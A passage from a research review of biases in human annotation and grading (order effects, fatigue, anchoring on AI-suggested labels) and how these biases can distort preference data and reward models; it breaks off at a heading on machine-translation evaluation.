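*Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?* (Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner, 2006) found assimilation instead. At the 2004 Olympics, gymnasts tended to score higher after a high-scoring gymnast. The correlation was 0.31 after the researchers controlled for order of appearance, which was related to ability. This control may not be enough, because if gymnasts of similar ability compete one after another, their scores will be correlated even when the judges are unbiased.

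The follow-up experiments give better evidence of the cause. Participants scored the second of two gymnasts closer to the first when they believed both came from the same country, and further from the first when they believed the countries differed. The explanation is that judges quickly decide whether two performances are broadly alike, then look for evidence that fits. When a mediocre routine follows an excellent one, judges who expect similarity notice its strengths, and those who expect a difference notice its faults.

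*Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (Haar, 2004) reports the same reversal in exam grading. Before grading two students, participants did an apparently unrelated task that led them to look for either similarities or differences. Those looking for similarities were more likely to show assimilation in their grading, and those looking for differences were more likely to show contrast.

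But similarity had the opposite effect in interviews and asylum courts, where it made the negative influence of the previous case stronger. Similarity may both make the previous item easier to remember and affect whether the comparison ends in assimilation or contrast. Interviewers are trying to tell candidates apart, which could keep them looking for differences even between similar people. Preference annotators have much the same job, so contrast might be more likely there too, although we can't safely infer this from interviews.

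Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, analysed 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Games and found contrast within rounds. Over the whole of each of the eight events, successive scores were positively correlated, which looked like assimilation. But divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower, so high scores cluster early and low scores late.

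Even this result may be partly an artefact. A dive can't follow itself, so the best dive in a round always follows a worse one. In a round of eight dives in random order, this produces an average correlation of about −0.14 between successive scores, even if the judges have no bias. Radbruch and Schiprowski corrected for the same problem when they checked that their candidates were in random order.

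Studies of essay marking have also found both contrast and assimilation. In early experiments, markers showed contrast by giving mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. These markers were mostly untrained and read only a few essays. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analysed 146,727 scores from 88 trained markers in a Chinese examination. A computer distributed the essays at random, yet markers gave higher scores when more of their previous nine scores had been high. This pattern was weaker among experienced markers, and Zhao and colleagues interpret it as assimilation. However, a marker who was lenient in the morning and strict in the afternoon would produce a similar pattern even if no essay influenced the next.

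### Crowdsourced labels

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in datasets that language researchers had collected from online workers. In one task, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in a second, they judged which of two events happened first. After leaving out workers who gave the same answer throughout, Mathur and colleagues found that people tended to alternate between the two answers. If a worker had a 50% chance of choosing an answer, having just given that answer would lower the chance to about 45% in the first task and 37% in the second. The analysis controlled for experts' answers, so alternation in the correct labels doesn't explain the result.

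Ratings of translations moved in the other direction, toward the previous score. Workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well each of 100 translations preserved the meaning. When the previous score was one standard deviation higher, reliable workers rated the next translation 0.03 standard deviations higher. For workers whose ratings had failed the quality checks, the increase was 0.19. Among reliable workers, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they had learned how to use the scale.

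In a third dataset, workers rated the emotions in news headlines. Those who agreed reasonably well with experts showed no significant effect. They gave several other ratings between two scores for the same emotion, which may have weakened the earlier score's influence.

The effect on translations is small for a reliable worker, but the analysis may understate it. Mathur and colleagues measured a translation's true quality by its average score from at least 15 workers. Those workers all saw the translations in the same order, so the average included any error they shared.

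A simpler comparison gave a larger effect. Using one worker's score for each translation, those that followed a high-scoring translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. The gap was still 0.12 when 15 workers' scores were averaged. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in quality, because the data contained only 12 batches and good translations may have followed other good ones by chance.

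### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared error

Crowdsourcing projects often shuffle the items once to create a batch, then give that batch to several workers. Suppose responses A and B both deserve a score of 5. In the shuffled batch, A happens to follow an excellent response and B a poor one. Contrast lowers A's score by 0.3 points and raises B's by 0.3. Each annotator's score also contains random error with a standard deviation of 1.

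A's average will be about 4.7 and B's about 5.3, however many annotators take part. Each average is uncertain by about 0.45 with five annotators and by 0.04 with 500. Adding annotators only makes the false difference look more certain, as it does when one response always comes first.

If each annotator sees the items in a separately shuffled order, A follows an excellent response for some people and a poor one for others. The previous item's influence then becomes random error, and the averages for A and B approach the same value as judgments accumulate. Mathur and colleagues recommend this remedy, but some of the effect remains when there are few judgments. In a simulation by Radbruch and Schiprowski, increasing the number of interviews per candidate from three to about ten halved the remaining effect.

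A fixed order does less harm when researchers only want to compare the systems that produced the responses. If they randomly mix the systems' outputs, each system's responses should follow good and bad responses about as often as any other system's do across a large dataset. However, scores for individual responses remain biased, which matters for reward models because they learn from individual responses or pairs.

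Pairwise comparison offers some protection against the influence of the previous item. If an excellent pair makes an annotator stricter about both responses in the next pair, the difference between them may hardly change. But a habit of alternating could still affect the choice, since an annotator who has picked Response 1 four times in a row may start to expect Response 2 to be better. If everyone sees the same pairs in the same order, with the same response on each side, many annotators will have this expectation at the same pair and lean towards the same response.

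## Fatigue, time pressure and drift during a session

Annotators' standards, effort or accuracy can also change gradually over a session or project, regardless of the previous item. This is called drift. Suppose a worker labels 30% of tweets as hateful in the first hour and 24% in the third, although the tweets were in random order. The worker may be tired and answering "no" by default, or rushing to finish. They may have learned with practice that some of the tweets they first labelled hateful were harmless. After reading hundreds of insults, they may call only worse ones hateful, or they may have become more lenient in general.

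### Telling five changes apart

These explanations predict different patterns in the data, although several of them can operate at once.

| Change | Response times | Agreement | Same item judged again later | Label rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling effort | Usually shorter, even for long items | Falls | Answers change in both directions | Move towards an easy or habitual answer |
| Faster responses | Shorter | Falls only if the annotator is rushing | Answers change more only if the annotator is rushing | Little change unless the annotator is rushing |
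| Learning | Shorter, then level off | Rises | Early mistakes disappear | Move towards the experts' rate, then level off |
| Shifting threshold | Little change | Falls with annotators who have just started | Borderline items change, mostly in one direction | One label becomes steadily more or less common |
| Growing leniency | Little change | Falls with annotators who have just started | Scores rise | High scores become more common |

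Response times alone are a poor guide, because three of the five reasons can shorten them. Tiredness can even lengthen them if people need more time to take in the same information.

Asking the question in two opposite forms can help separate growing leniency from a growing habit of answering "no". If half the annotators decide whether each tweet is hateful and the other half decide whether it is acceptable, growing leniency should produce fewer "hateful" labels and more "acceptable" ones, while a growing habit of answering "no" should reduce both.

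Shifting thresholds, changes in leniency and strictness carried over from the previous item all matter less in pairwise comparison than when responses are rated one at a time. Falling effort can still be a problem, because an annotator who starts satisficing late in a session may skim the second response, which could increase position bias.

### Labelling tweets as hateful

*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) collected labels for the same tweets under five versions of a task, with up to 50 tweets per annotator. In one version, annotators chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither on a single screen. In two others, they answered separate questions about hate speech and offensive language for each tweet, and the two versions differed in which question came first. In a fourth, they judged all their tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language.

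In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck and colleagues found that the order of tweets affected annotators' judgments. If the share of tweets labelled hateful falls during such a task, we can't identify the cause from the fall alone. Comparing versions of the task that ask at different points whether tweets are offensive could help a little. If people apply fewer labels as they tire, they should find fewer tweets offensive when that question comes in a second pass. But by then they have also read every tweet once, so their threshold for calling a tweet offensive may have changed.

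It is also unclear whether early or late labels are better. *Annotation Sensitivity* notes that the correct answer is hard to define for hate speech, and finds no reason to trust the tweets' original labels more than the new ones. Without a trusted answer, it is difficult to distinguish learning from a shifting threshold.

### Thirty million grading records

Canvas is a website where students submit work and teachers grade it. For *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) obtained about 30 million records of human grading from the University of Michigan and kept about 10 million after removing pass-or-fail tasks, attendance marks and other unsuitable records. They compared each submission's score with its place in the grader's queue, controlling for the grader and for the student's background and past results.

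Scores fell steadily as grading went on. Compared with the first ten submissions, those graded 11th to 20th scored 0.05 standard deviations lower, those graded 31st to 40th 0.11 lower, and those graded 51st to 60th 0.21 lower. Later comments were also more negative and less polite, even for work with the same score. If graders were only learning the range of quality, the decline should have levelled off much sooner.

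Canvas sorts students by surname by default, and many graders follow that order. These graders gave students with surnames late in the alphabet lower scores than graders who followed no alphabetical order did. When graders worked from Z to A, students early in the alphabet were disadvantaged instead. This reversal is the strongest evidence against the possibility that graders, who choose their own order, simply left worse submissions until late, because differences between the students are unlikely to explain it.

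The disadvantage for any one student was small. The paper's text gives the loss for surnames from U to Z as 0.15 standard deviations, but its graph shows no group gaining or losing more than about 0.02. The graph is more believable because the measured effect of queue position, combined with how often each group appeared in each part of the queue, implies a gap of only about 0.04 between the A-to-E and U-to-Z groups. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports the gap as 0.6 points out of 100.

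Pei and colleagues also argue that the quality of grading fell, because students graded late in the queue were more likely to request a regrade. The last ten places had about 3 more requests per 1,000 submissions than the first ten. But the researchers defined a submission's place by the last time its grade changed, so if a student complained and the grader then changed the mark, the submission moved to the end of the queue. That would link late places with complaints even if graders never tired. Comparing students by surname avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no significant increase in requests for the U-to-Z group.

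There is better evidence that work graded later in a session gets lower scores than that graders become less accurate. Tiredness could lower scores, but graders could also be raising their standards or getting better at spotting common mistakes. Earlier, smaller studies found no significant relationship between when work was graded and its score, so the effect may also vary between graders and subjects.

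### Evaluations that rise with experience

Over longer periods, scores can rise instead. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, O'Connor and Cheema report that judges' ratings rose over 20 seasons of a television dance competition, and that university professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again.

Better dancing or better teaching could explain both results. But ratings also rose in an experiment in which people rated short stories over two weeks. The stories were in random order, so the later ones were no better on average and quality can't explain the rise. O'Connor and Cheema attribute it to fluency, meaning that judging came to feel easier and this made the judgments more positive. Their analysis supports this explanation but can't establish it, since anything else that changed over the two weeks could have affected both the feeling of ease and the ratings.

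The Canvas and short-story results don't necessarily conflict. Grading a pile of essays may take an afternoon, whereas the story ratings were spread over two weeks. Tiredness could lower scores within a day while experience raises them from week to week, although neither study tested both effects.

If annotators do become more lenient over a project, comparing ratings from different months becomes unreliable. Suppose annotators give one chatbot's responses an average of 2.8 out of 4 in March and a newer chatbot's responses 3.0 in June. Some or all of the difference could come from increased leniency. Mixing responses from both chatbots into every session would prevent this, because each annotator would then judge both at the same stage.

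### Effort, speed and breaks

Researchers can test whether people put in less effort late in a task by asking the same question at different points. In *The Effect of Question Positioning on Data Quality in Web Surveys*, Neuert (2024) placed a question at the beginning of a questionnaire for some people and at the end for others, once in an eye-tracking study and once in an online survey. Various measures of data quality were worse at the end. Because the question was the same, its difficulty can't explain the difference. However, the 2026 study of survey item placement found only modest and inconsistent effects.

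Annotators may also speed up for reasons other than tiredness. Those paid per item earn more by working faster, and a time limit can make even a rested annotator skim. A project could test this by randomly assigning people to payment per item or per hour, and to a strict time limit or none. Differences between the groups in the first few items would reflect pay or time pressure, because nobody would be tired yet. Differences that grew during the session would suggest that pay or time pressure also affects how quickly people tire or lose interest.

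Breaks can also help distinguish fatigue from learning, since a tired annotator should recover after a rest, while one who has learned the task should keep most of that skill. Fatigue is a good explanation if agreement falls during a session and jumps back after a break, while learning is more likely if agreement rises and stays high through the break.

### The parole judges

The most famous evidence about breaks comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who analysed 1,112 rulings from Israeli parole hearings. The judges worked in three sessions a day, separated by a snack and by lunch. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to keep the prisoner in prison.

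One objection is that the order of cases wasn't random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. Those prisoners are less likely to get parole at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for lawyers. Glöckner notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) that they didn't report whether the decline became smaller.

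The size of the effect is also suspicious. A fall from 65% to 5% cuts the odds of parole from about 1.86 to about 0.05, a 35-fold drop. That is equivalent to 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. By comparison, an experiment on mental depletion with 2,142 people in 23 laboratories found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. Lakens (2017) argues in *Impossibly hungry judges* that no psychological process could produce the parole result, so people should stop citing it. The size is a good reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't show that fatigue had no effect.

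Glöckner proposed that approval rates could fall at the end of a session because of which cases judges hear last. Decisions to grant parole took 7.4 minutes on average, and refusals took 5.2. A judge who wants to finish before lunch may avoid starting a case that looks long, so the last cases would tend to be short ones, which more often end in refusal. Suppose that 36 of every 100 prisoners deserve parole. If a quarter of their cases and half of the other 64 were short enough to fit into the last few minutes, the judge could hear 9 deserving cases and 32 undeserving ones. The approval rate at the end of the session would then be 22%, even if the judge decided every case correctly.

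In Glöckner's simulations, this process produced a decline similar to the real one. But the process requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say judges didn't know its details in advance. When Glöckner simulated judges without this foresight, the decline disappeared. It returned when successive rulings were slightly correlated and the analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had done. Long cases are more likely to run past the planned end of a session, so leaving out the last cases removes more approvals than refusals.

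*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) examined 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting, including those at the end of each session. Approvals fell from about 60% to about 30%, roughly half the original drop. Neither the presence of lawyers nor their experience explained the decline, and the researchers found little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length. Officials told them that the prison service had set the order of cases at random, which contradicts the earlier interviews.

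A real decline in these hearings therefore seems likely, but the original study probably overestimated it. Two of the new study's four researchers also worked on the original, so an independent analysis would be valuable. The cause is also unclear. Meier and colleagues mention hunger and mood as well as mental fatigue, and they cite a study of asylum courts in which judges were less likely to approve the earlier cases.

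People often cite the parole result as an argument for automated legal decisions. Chatziathanasiou's *Beware the Lure of Narratives* warns against this because the effect is doubtful.

### A test with telephone nurses

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) is a more careful test of decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions is tiring and makes later decisions worse. It uses data from a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-level scale.

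The researchers used 203,100 earlier judgments by 200 nurses to find fair comparisons, then registered their hypotheses and analysis before the main study. The first comparison covered the hours when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Calls went to the available nurses more or less at random, so tired and fresh nurses dealt with similar callers at the same time of day. The second comparison was between calls just before and just after breaks during busy periods.

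The study found no evidence for either of two predicted effects of fatigue. One was that tired nurses would choose their own most common rating more often, because that takes less thought. The other was that they would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a caller for care is safer than missing a serious illness. In every main test, the data favoured no effect over the predicted effect by more than 22 to 1.

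This evidence is stronger than the parole studies because chance determined which nurse took a call and the researchers couldn't choose their hypotheses after seeing the results. Andersson and colleagues criticise much of the earlier research for allowing this. Studies have interpreted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer recommendations for surgery and higher urgency ratings as signs of fatigue, so a researcher can easily find some sign of it.

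The test doesn't rule out a weaker effect, or a larger one in other kinds of work. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 forecasts of company earnings, which were less accurate when analysts had issued many forecasts that day. Annotators may also differ from nurses, because a lapse in attention can endanger a patient but carries very little risk in a comparison of two recipes.

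### Strain shared by preference annotators

If tiredness strikes annotators at different times and affects their choices in different ways, averaging will remove much of its influence. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' preferences in the same direction, an effect that averaging would not largely remove. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no measured effect.

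One hypothesis is that sustained strain, for example from reading a lot about violence, abuse or self-harm, might lead annotators to prefer chatbot responses that comfort the user immediately, validate their feelings without reservation and put off giving advice. Strain is well documented among content moderators, who decide whether to remove disturbing material, but much less so among people who compare chatbot responses.

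Let p₀ be the probability that an annotator without strain chooses the more comforting of two responses. If a fraction f of judgments come from annotators under strain, and strain raises that probability by s, the average probability is

p₀ + f·s.

Suppose the two responses are equally good, so p₀ is 0.50. If strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by 0.15 in those judgments, the average probability becomes 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions brings the observed share closer to 0.53, not 0.50. In the Bradley–Terry model, the comforting response would get a score 0.12 higher than the other. This gap is small for one pair, but if it recurs across thousands of conversations about distress, the reward model could learn to reward the comforting style.

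Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of disturbing material may also give correlated answers. Correlation doesn't change the average shift of 0.03, but it makes the average less certain. For groups of n annotators with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of annotators is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, because no one has directly measured the correlation among preference annotators.

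Developers usually test a reward model on preferences held out from its training. If the same strained workforce supplied those preferences, the test would not reveal the bias, because the reward model would correctly predict the biased choices.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that an audit look for preferences that shift during a session, especially after many disturbing prompts, and for several annotators shifting at about the same time. Their hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after the auditor accounted for topic, chatbot version and changes in the guidelines. Preference datasets rarely record breaks, workload or what each annotator had read earlier, so the auditor would have to rely on indirect signs, such as gaps between timestamps and the share of recent prompts that were disturbing.

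Outsiders can carry out the part of the plan that examines chatbots rather than annotators. They would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, to three versions of one language model and measure how quickly and strongly each response comforts the user. The versions could differ because of strained annotators, but also because of other training data or a developer's decision to make the chatbot warmer.

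An experiment with annotators would be more informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing people under neutral and stressful conditions, which would require ethical review because of the possible harm. Projects whose annotators have to read disturbing material anyway could run a milder experiment. They could randomize whether each annotator starts with a disturbing batch or a neutral one, and have everyone judge the same pairs between the two batches.

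## Anchoring on suggested labels and displayed scores

Annotators sometimes see a suggested answer before they give their own. In pre-annotation, a machine usually labels or scores the items first and people then check its work, which can be quicker than starting from nothing. Seeing the suggestion first can pull the annotator's judgment towards it.

Psychologists call this pull anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number from 0 to 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those given the number 10 and 45 among those given 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

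People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

### Four reasons to follow a suggestion

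Insufficient adjustment can affect annotators too. Someone who would have scored a translation at 50 may start from a suggested 80 and stop at 65. Annotators may also follow a machine's label for other reasons. They may trust the machine more than themselves, or want to save effort, since accepting a label often takes fewer clicks than correcting it. The label may also contain useful information because, unlike the number on the wheel, it is often right. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes, a language model correctly linked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to the label "vegetarian" after human annotators had missed the connection.

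Researchers can partly separate these reasons. Hiding where a suggestion came from reduces the role of trust, and making corrections easier reduces the role of effort. Real information should improve accuracy when the suggestion is right, while the other three also lead people to accept wrong suggestions.

### Correcting grammatical labels

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, had two annotators label the part of speech of each word in English sentences. The annotators worked either from scratch or by correcting the output of automatic taggers, whose accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 96.4%. Correcting the best tagger's output for ten sentences took each annotator about 2.5 minutes, compared with 7.5 and 11.5 minutes from scratch.

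The effect on accuracy depended on both the annotator and the tagger:

| Annotator | From scratch, then with the 96.4% tagger | From scratch, then with the 81.6% tagger |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 98.4%, then 98.2% | 98.1%, then 95.8% |
| Less accurate | 94.1%, then 97.1% | 94.6%, then 95.2% |

Each comparison covered only 25 sentences. The annotators had already labelled the same sentences once, which may explain some of the weaker annotator's improvement but can't explain the stronger annotator's losses. Agreement between the two rose from 0.947 to 0.983 with the best tagger, where 1 is perfect agreement. The stronger annotator also made fewer random errors and more systematic ones, such as labelling past participles as adjectives, an error the tagger often made.

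Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured how such errors affect tests of the program that suggested the labels. For each of 360 sentences, one trained student labelled the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed the labels. Two more students each corrected the output of a different program, Turbo or RBG. The researchers then used the three resulting answer keys to score how well both programs identified the grammatical relations between words.

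| Program | Score on the human key | Score on the key made from its own output | Score on the key made from the other program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 87.9% | 84.9% |

Each program scored best on the key made by correcting its own output, but those keys were worse than the human key. Where the keys differed, a fifth student judged the options without knowing their sources and preferred the human label in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the program and the type of label. Part of this advantage may be because an extra person worked on the human key.

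Trust in machines probably doesn't explain the bias, because the reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. They also had to mark each word as approved or corrected, so they couldn't skip any. The worst labels were those that only one program had suggested. When a reviewer had accepted one of these, the judge preferred the human label 74% to 85% of the time. When both programs had suggested the same label, the judge's preference was much closer to even. Comparing two programs' suggestions therefore helps find those that need a careful check.

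### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the role of effort directly. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from ten company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

The researchers randomly varied three conditions, creating eight groups. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half the workers and all correct for the rest. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

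Having to enter the correct figure made workers more reluctant to reject suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Neither the early errors nor the bonus had a meaningful effect.

Among the roughly 1,200 workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. But scepticism was unusually useful in this experiment, because someone who rejected all seven suggestions without looking would have been right 57% of the time. If only one suggestion in twenty were wrong, sceptics might lose more by rejecting good suggestions than they gained by catching bad ones.

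The type of error mattered far more than any of the three manipulations. Workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Nobody worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors workers would have made anyway.

### Suggestions for subjective labels

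*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included a group that saw no suggested labels. In the main experiment, online workers chose from 20 labels to describe the themes of 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quotation. The other groups saw labels from the language model GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text attributed to AI, or already highlighted on the form.

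| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's accuracy score (F1) when people's labels are the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 came entirely from changes in the human answers.

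The suggestions didn't save time, although the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They did make annotators more confident, and they changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. The label for basing vaccine decisions on data was applied to 4 quotations without suggestions and 19 with them. Annotators working without suggestions may have overlooked the theme in some of the extra 15. But because the label is subjective, it is hard to show that the model's interpretation is better than the annotators' own.

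*When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) reports a more reassuring result on the subjective task of deciding whether claims in hateful and other messages were worth fact-checking. Labels made with a language model's help had a similar distribution to those from people working alone. This is evidence against a large overall shift, but the labels for individual messages could still differ.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

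Suppose annotators choose between two labels, and each is right 80% of the time when working alone. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.80² + 0.20² = 68% of cases if their errors are independent.

Now give them suggestions from a model that is right 70% of the time. Annotators are right 95% of the time when the suggestion is right, but only 30% of the time when it is wrong, about the same rate as for the hardest errors in the emissions experiment. Their accuracy becomes

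0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 75.5%.

Their agreement becomes

0.70 × (0.95² + 0.05²) + 0.30 × (0.30² + 0.70²) = 80.8%.

| Measure | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one annotator | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 89.6% | 76.0% |
| Model's apparent accuracy, with that majority as the answer key | 65.8% | 93.0% |

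A team that used agreement to check quality would conclude that the suggestions had helped. The model would also appear to be 93% accurate, although its true accuracy is 70%. With more annotators, the unassisted majority approaches 100% accuracy, while the assisted majority approaches the model's 70%, because most annotators accept each wrong suggestion. Real annotators make some of the same errors even without suggestions, so the unassisted figures are optimistic.

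### When suggestions help

Whether suggestions improve an annotator's accuracy depends on how often they are right and how much harm the wrong ones do. Let m be the model's accuracy and p the annotator's accuracy alone. Let a and b be the annotator's accuracy with right and wrong suggestions. Suggestions help if

m(a − p) > (1 − m)(p − b).

With the numbers above, the model would have to be right more than about 77% of the time to improve one annotator's accuracy, and more than about 88% of the time to improve the accuracy of a majority of three. If annotators were as accurate when shown a wrong suggestion as when shown no suggestion, b would equal p and even a weak model could help. Pre-annotation is therefore most useful when suggestions are accurate and their errors are easy to see.

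Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, came close to these conditions. They hired 21 professional translators to mark errors in German translations and then score each translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors. The researchers made the tool mark too much rather than too little, because deleting a false mark is easier than searching for a missed error.

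Assistance reduced the time per passage from 58 to 52 seconds. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, largely because the assisted annotations had more than three times as many marks. The correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533. To test whether assisted translators had stopped looking for errors themselves, the researchers inserted nonsense into some translations and left it unmarked. Translators marked it 71% of the time with assistance and 56% without.

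This is good evidence that the translators were not accepting suggestions blindly. But assisted translators scored the damaged version below the original in only 76% of cases, against 86% for unassisted translators. Their average score was also lower, at 76.7 against 81.8, perhaps because the marks drew attention to faults. Zouhar and colleagues also warn of a bias towards translation systems built on the same model as the tool. The assisted translators and the tool both ranked a system based on GPT-4 first.

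### Displayed scores and preferences

The closest evidence on preferences comes from experiments with recommender systems, which predict what people will like. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) displayed predicted ratings to people as they rated items. Participants rated towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate, although they could detect systems that manipulated predictions. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments, including two on television programmes, in which displayed predictions also anchored people's ratings.

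*Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (Emory Business) describes an experiment in which participants saw a prediction of how much they would like a joke. Predictions shown as a score out of five biased their ratings more than predictions shown on a graphic scale running from "hate it" to "love it".

These experiments involved ratings of single items, so the size of the effect may differ when people choose between two chatbot responses. But even occasional deference could matter. Suppose two responses are equally good, a fifth of annotators follow the displayed preference, and the rest split evenly. The suggested response gets 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60% of the choices, so its Bradley–Terry score is 0.41 higher than the other response's. A reward model trained on these choices would partly learn the preferences of the older model that made the suggestions.

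Suggestions can also bring back a position bias that random placement should have removed. If an automated judge picks response A because A came first in its input, the suggestion will favour A whichever side the annotator sees it on. Developers can reduce this bias by running the judge in both orders before showing its choice.

Some projects don't show annotators any scores. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators compared two responses without seeing automatic scores or the scorer's preference. Annotators may still be influenced by a chatbot's answer if they consult one themselves. The guideline for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, mentions the use of language models.

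### Reducing the influence of suggestions

Showing evidence instead of an answer keeps much of the useful information. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of an AI assistant's research. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

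People who saw only the assistant's search results and quotations were accurate 79.3% of the time when its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they were accurate 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were accurate 84% to 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than people working alone when it was wrong.

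Hiding the confidence score is a smaller precaution. Showing raters a verdict with a confidence score made them less accurate when the verdict was wrong. The verdict alone had no statistically significant effect, although the estimate was also negative. In a later round, when raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores lowered their accuracy overall.

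Another option is to ask annotators for a decision before showing them the suggestion, as *WhoSaidIt* did. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance. Projects should save both answers, because the first is unaffected by the suggestion and comparing it with the second shows what the suggestion changed. However, annotators do the full task before they get any help, so most of the time saving is lost.

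Planting wrong suggestions shows whether annotators are checking, and it may make them more careful. The translators accepted 84% of the tool's marks just before a passage with planted nonsense and 73% just after it. But in the emissions experiment, three wrong suggestions at the start had no lasting effect, so Beck and colleagues suggest spreading such checks throughout the task. The planted errors should also resemble the model's real mistakes, because an annotator who notices swapped digits may still miss an error that depends on the rules. General attention checks can't replace planted errors, since workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment passed them about equally often with and without suggestions.

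The best way to measure the remaining bias is to have people label a random sample of items without suggestions. A project can then use only those labels to test the model. The sample has to be fairly large. In the worked example, an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy from 80% to 75.5% would require about 1,300 independent judgments in each group, even if the correct answers were known. Detecting the misleading rise in agreement would take only about 180 pairs of judgments per group.

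Preferably, these annotators should not have worked with suggestions before. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that, after the suggestions stopped, the bias faded in one field but persisted in another.

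## Order effects when people evaluate machine translation and generated text

Researchers have repeatedly changed how people judge machine translation, and each format is prone to different order effects. The changes are easiest to follow at WMT, a yearly conference where research groups submit translation systems and human annotators judge the output.

### From rankings to error marking

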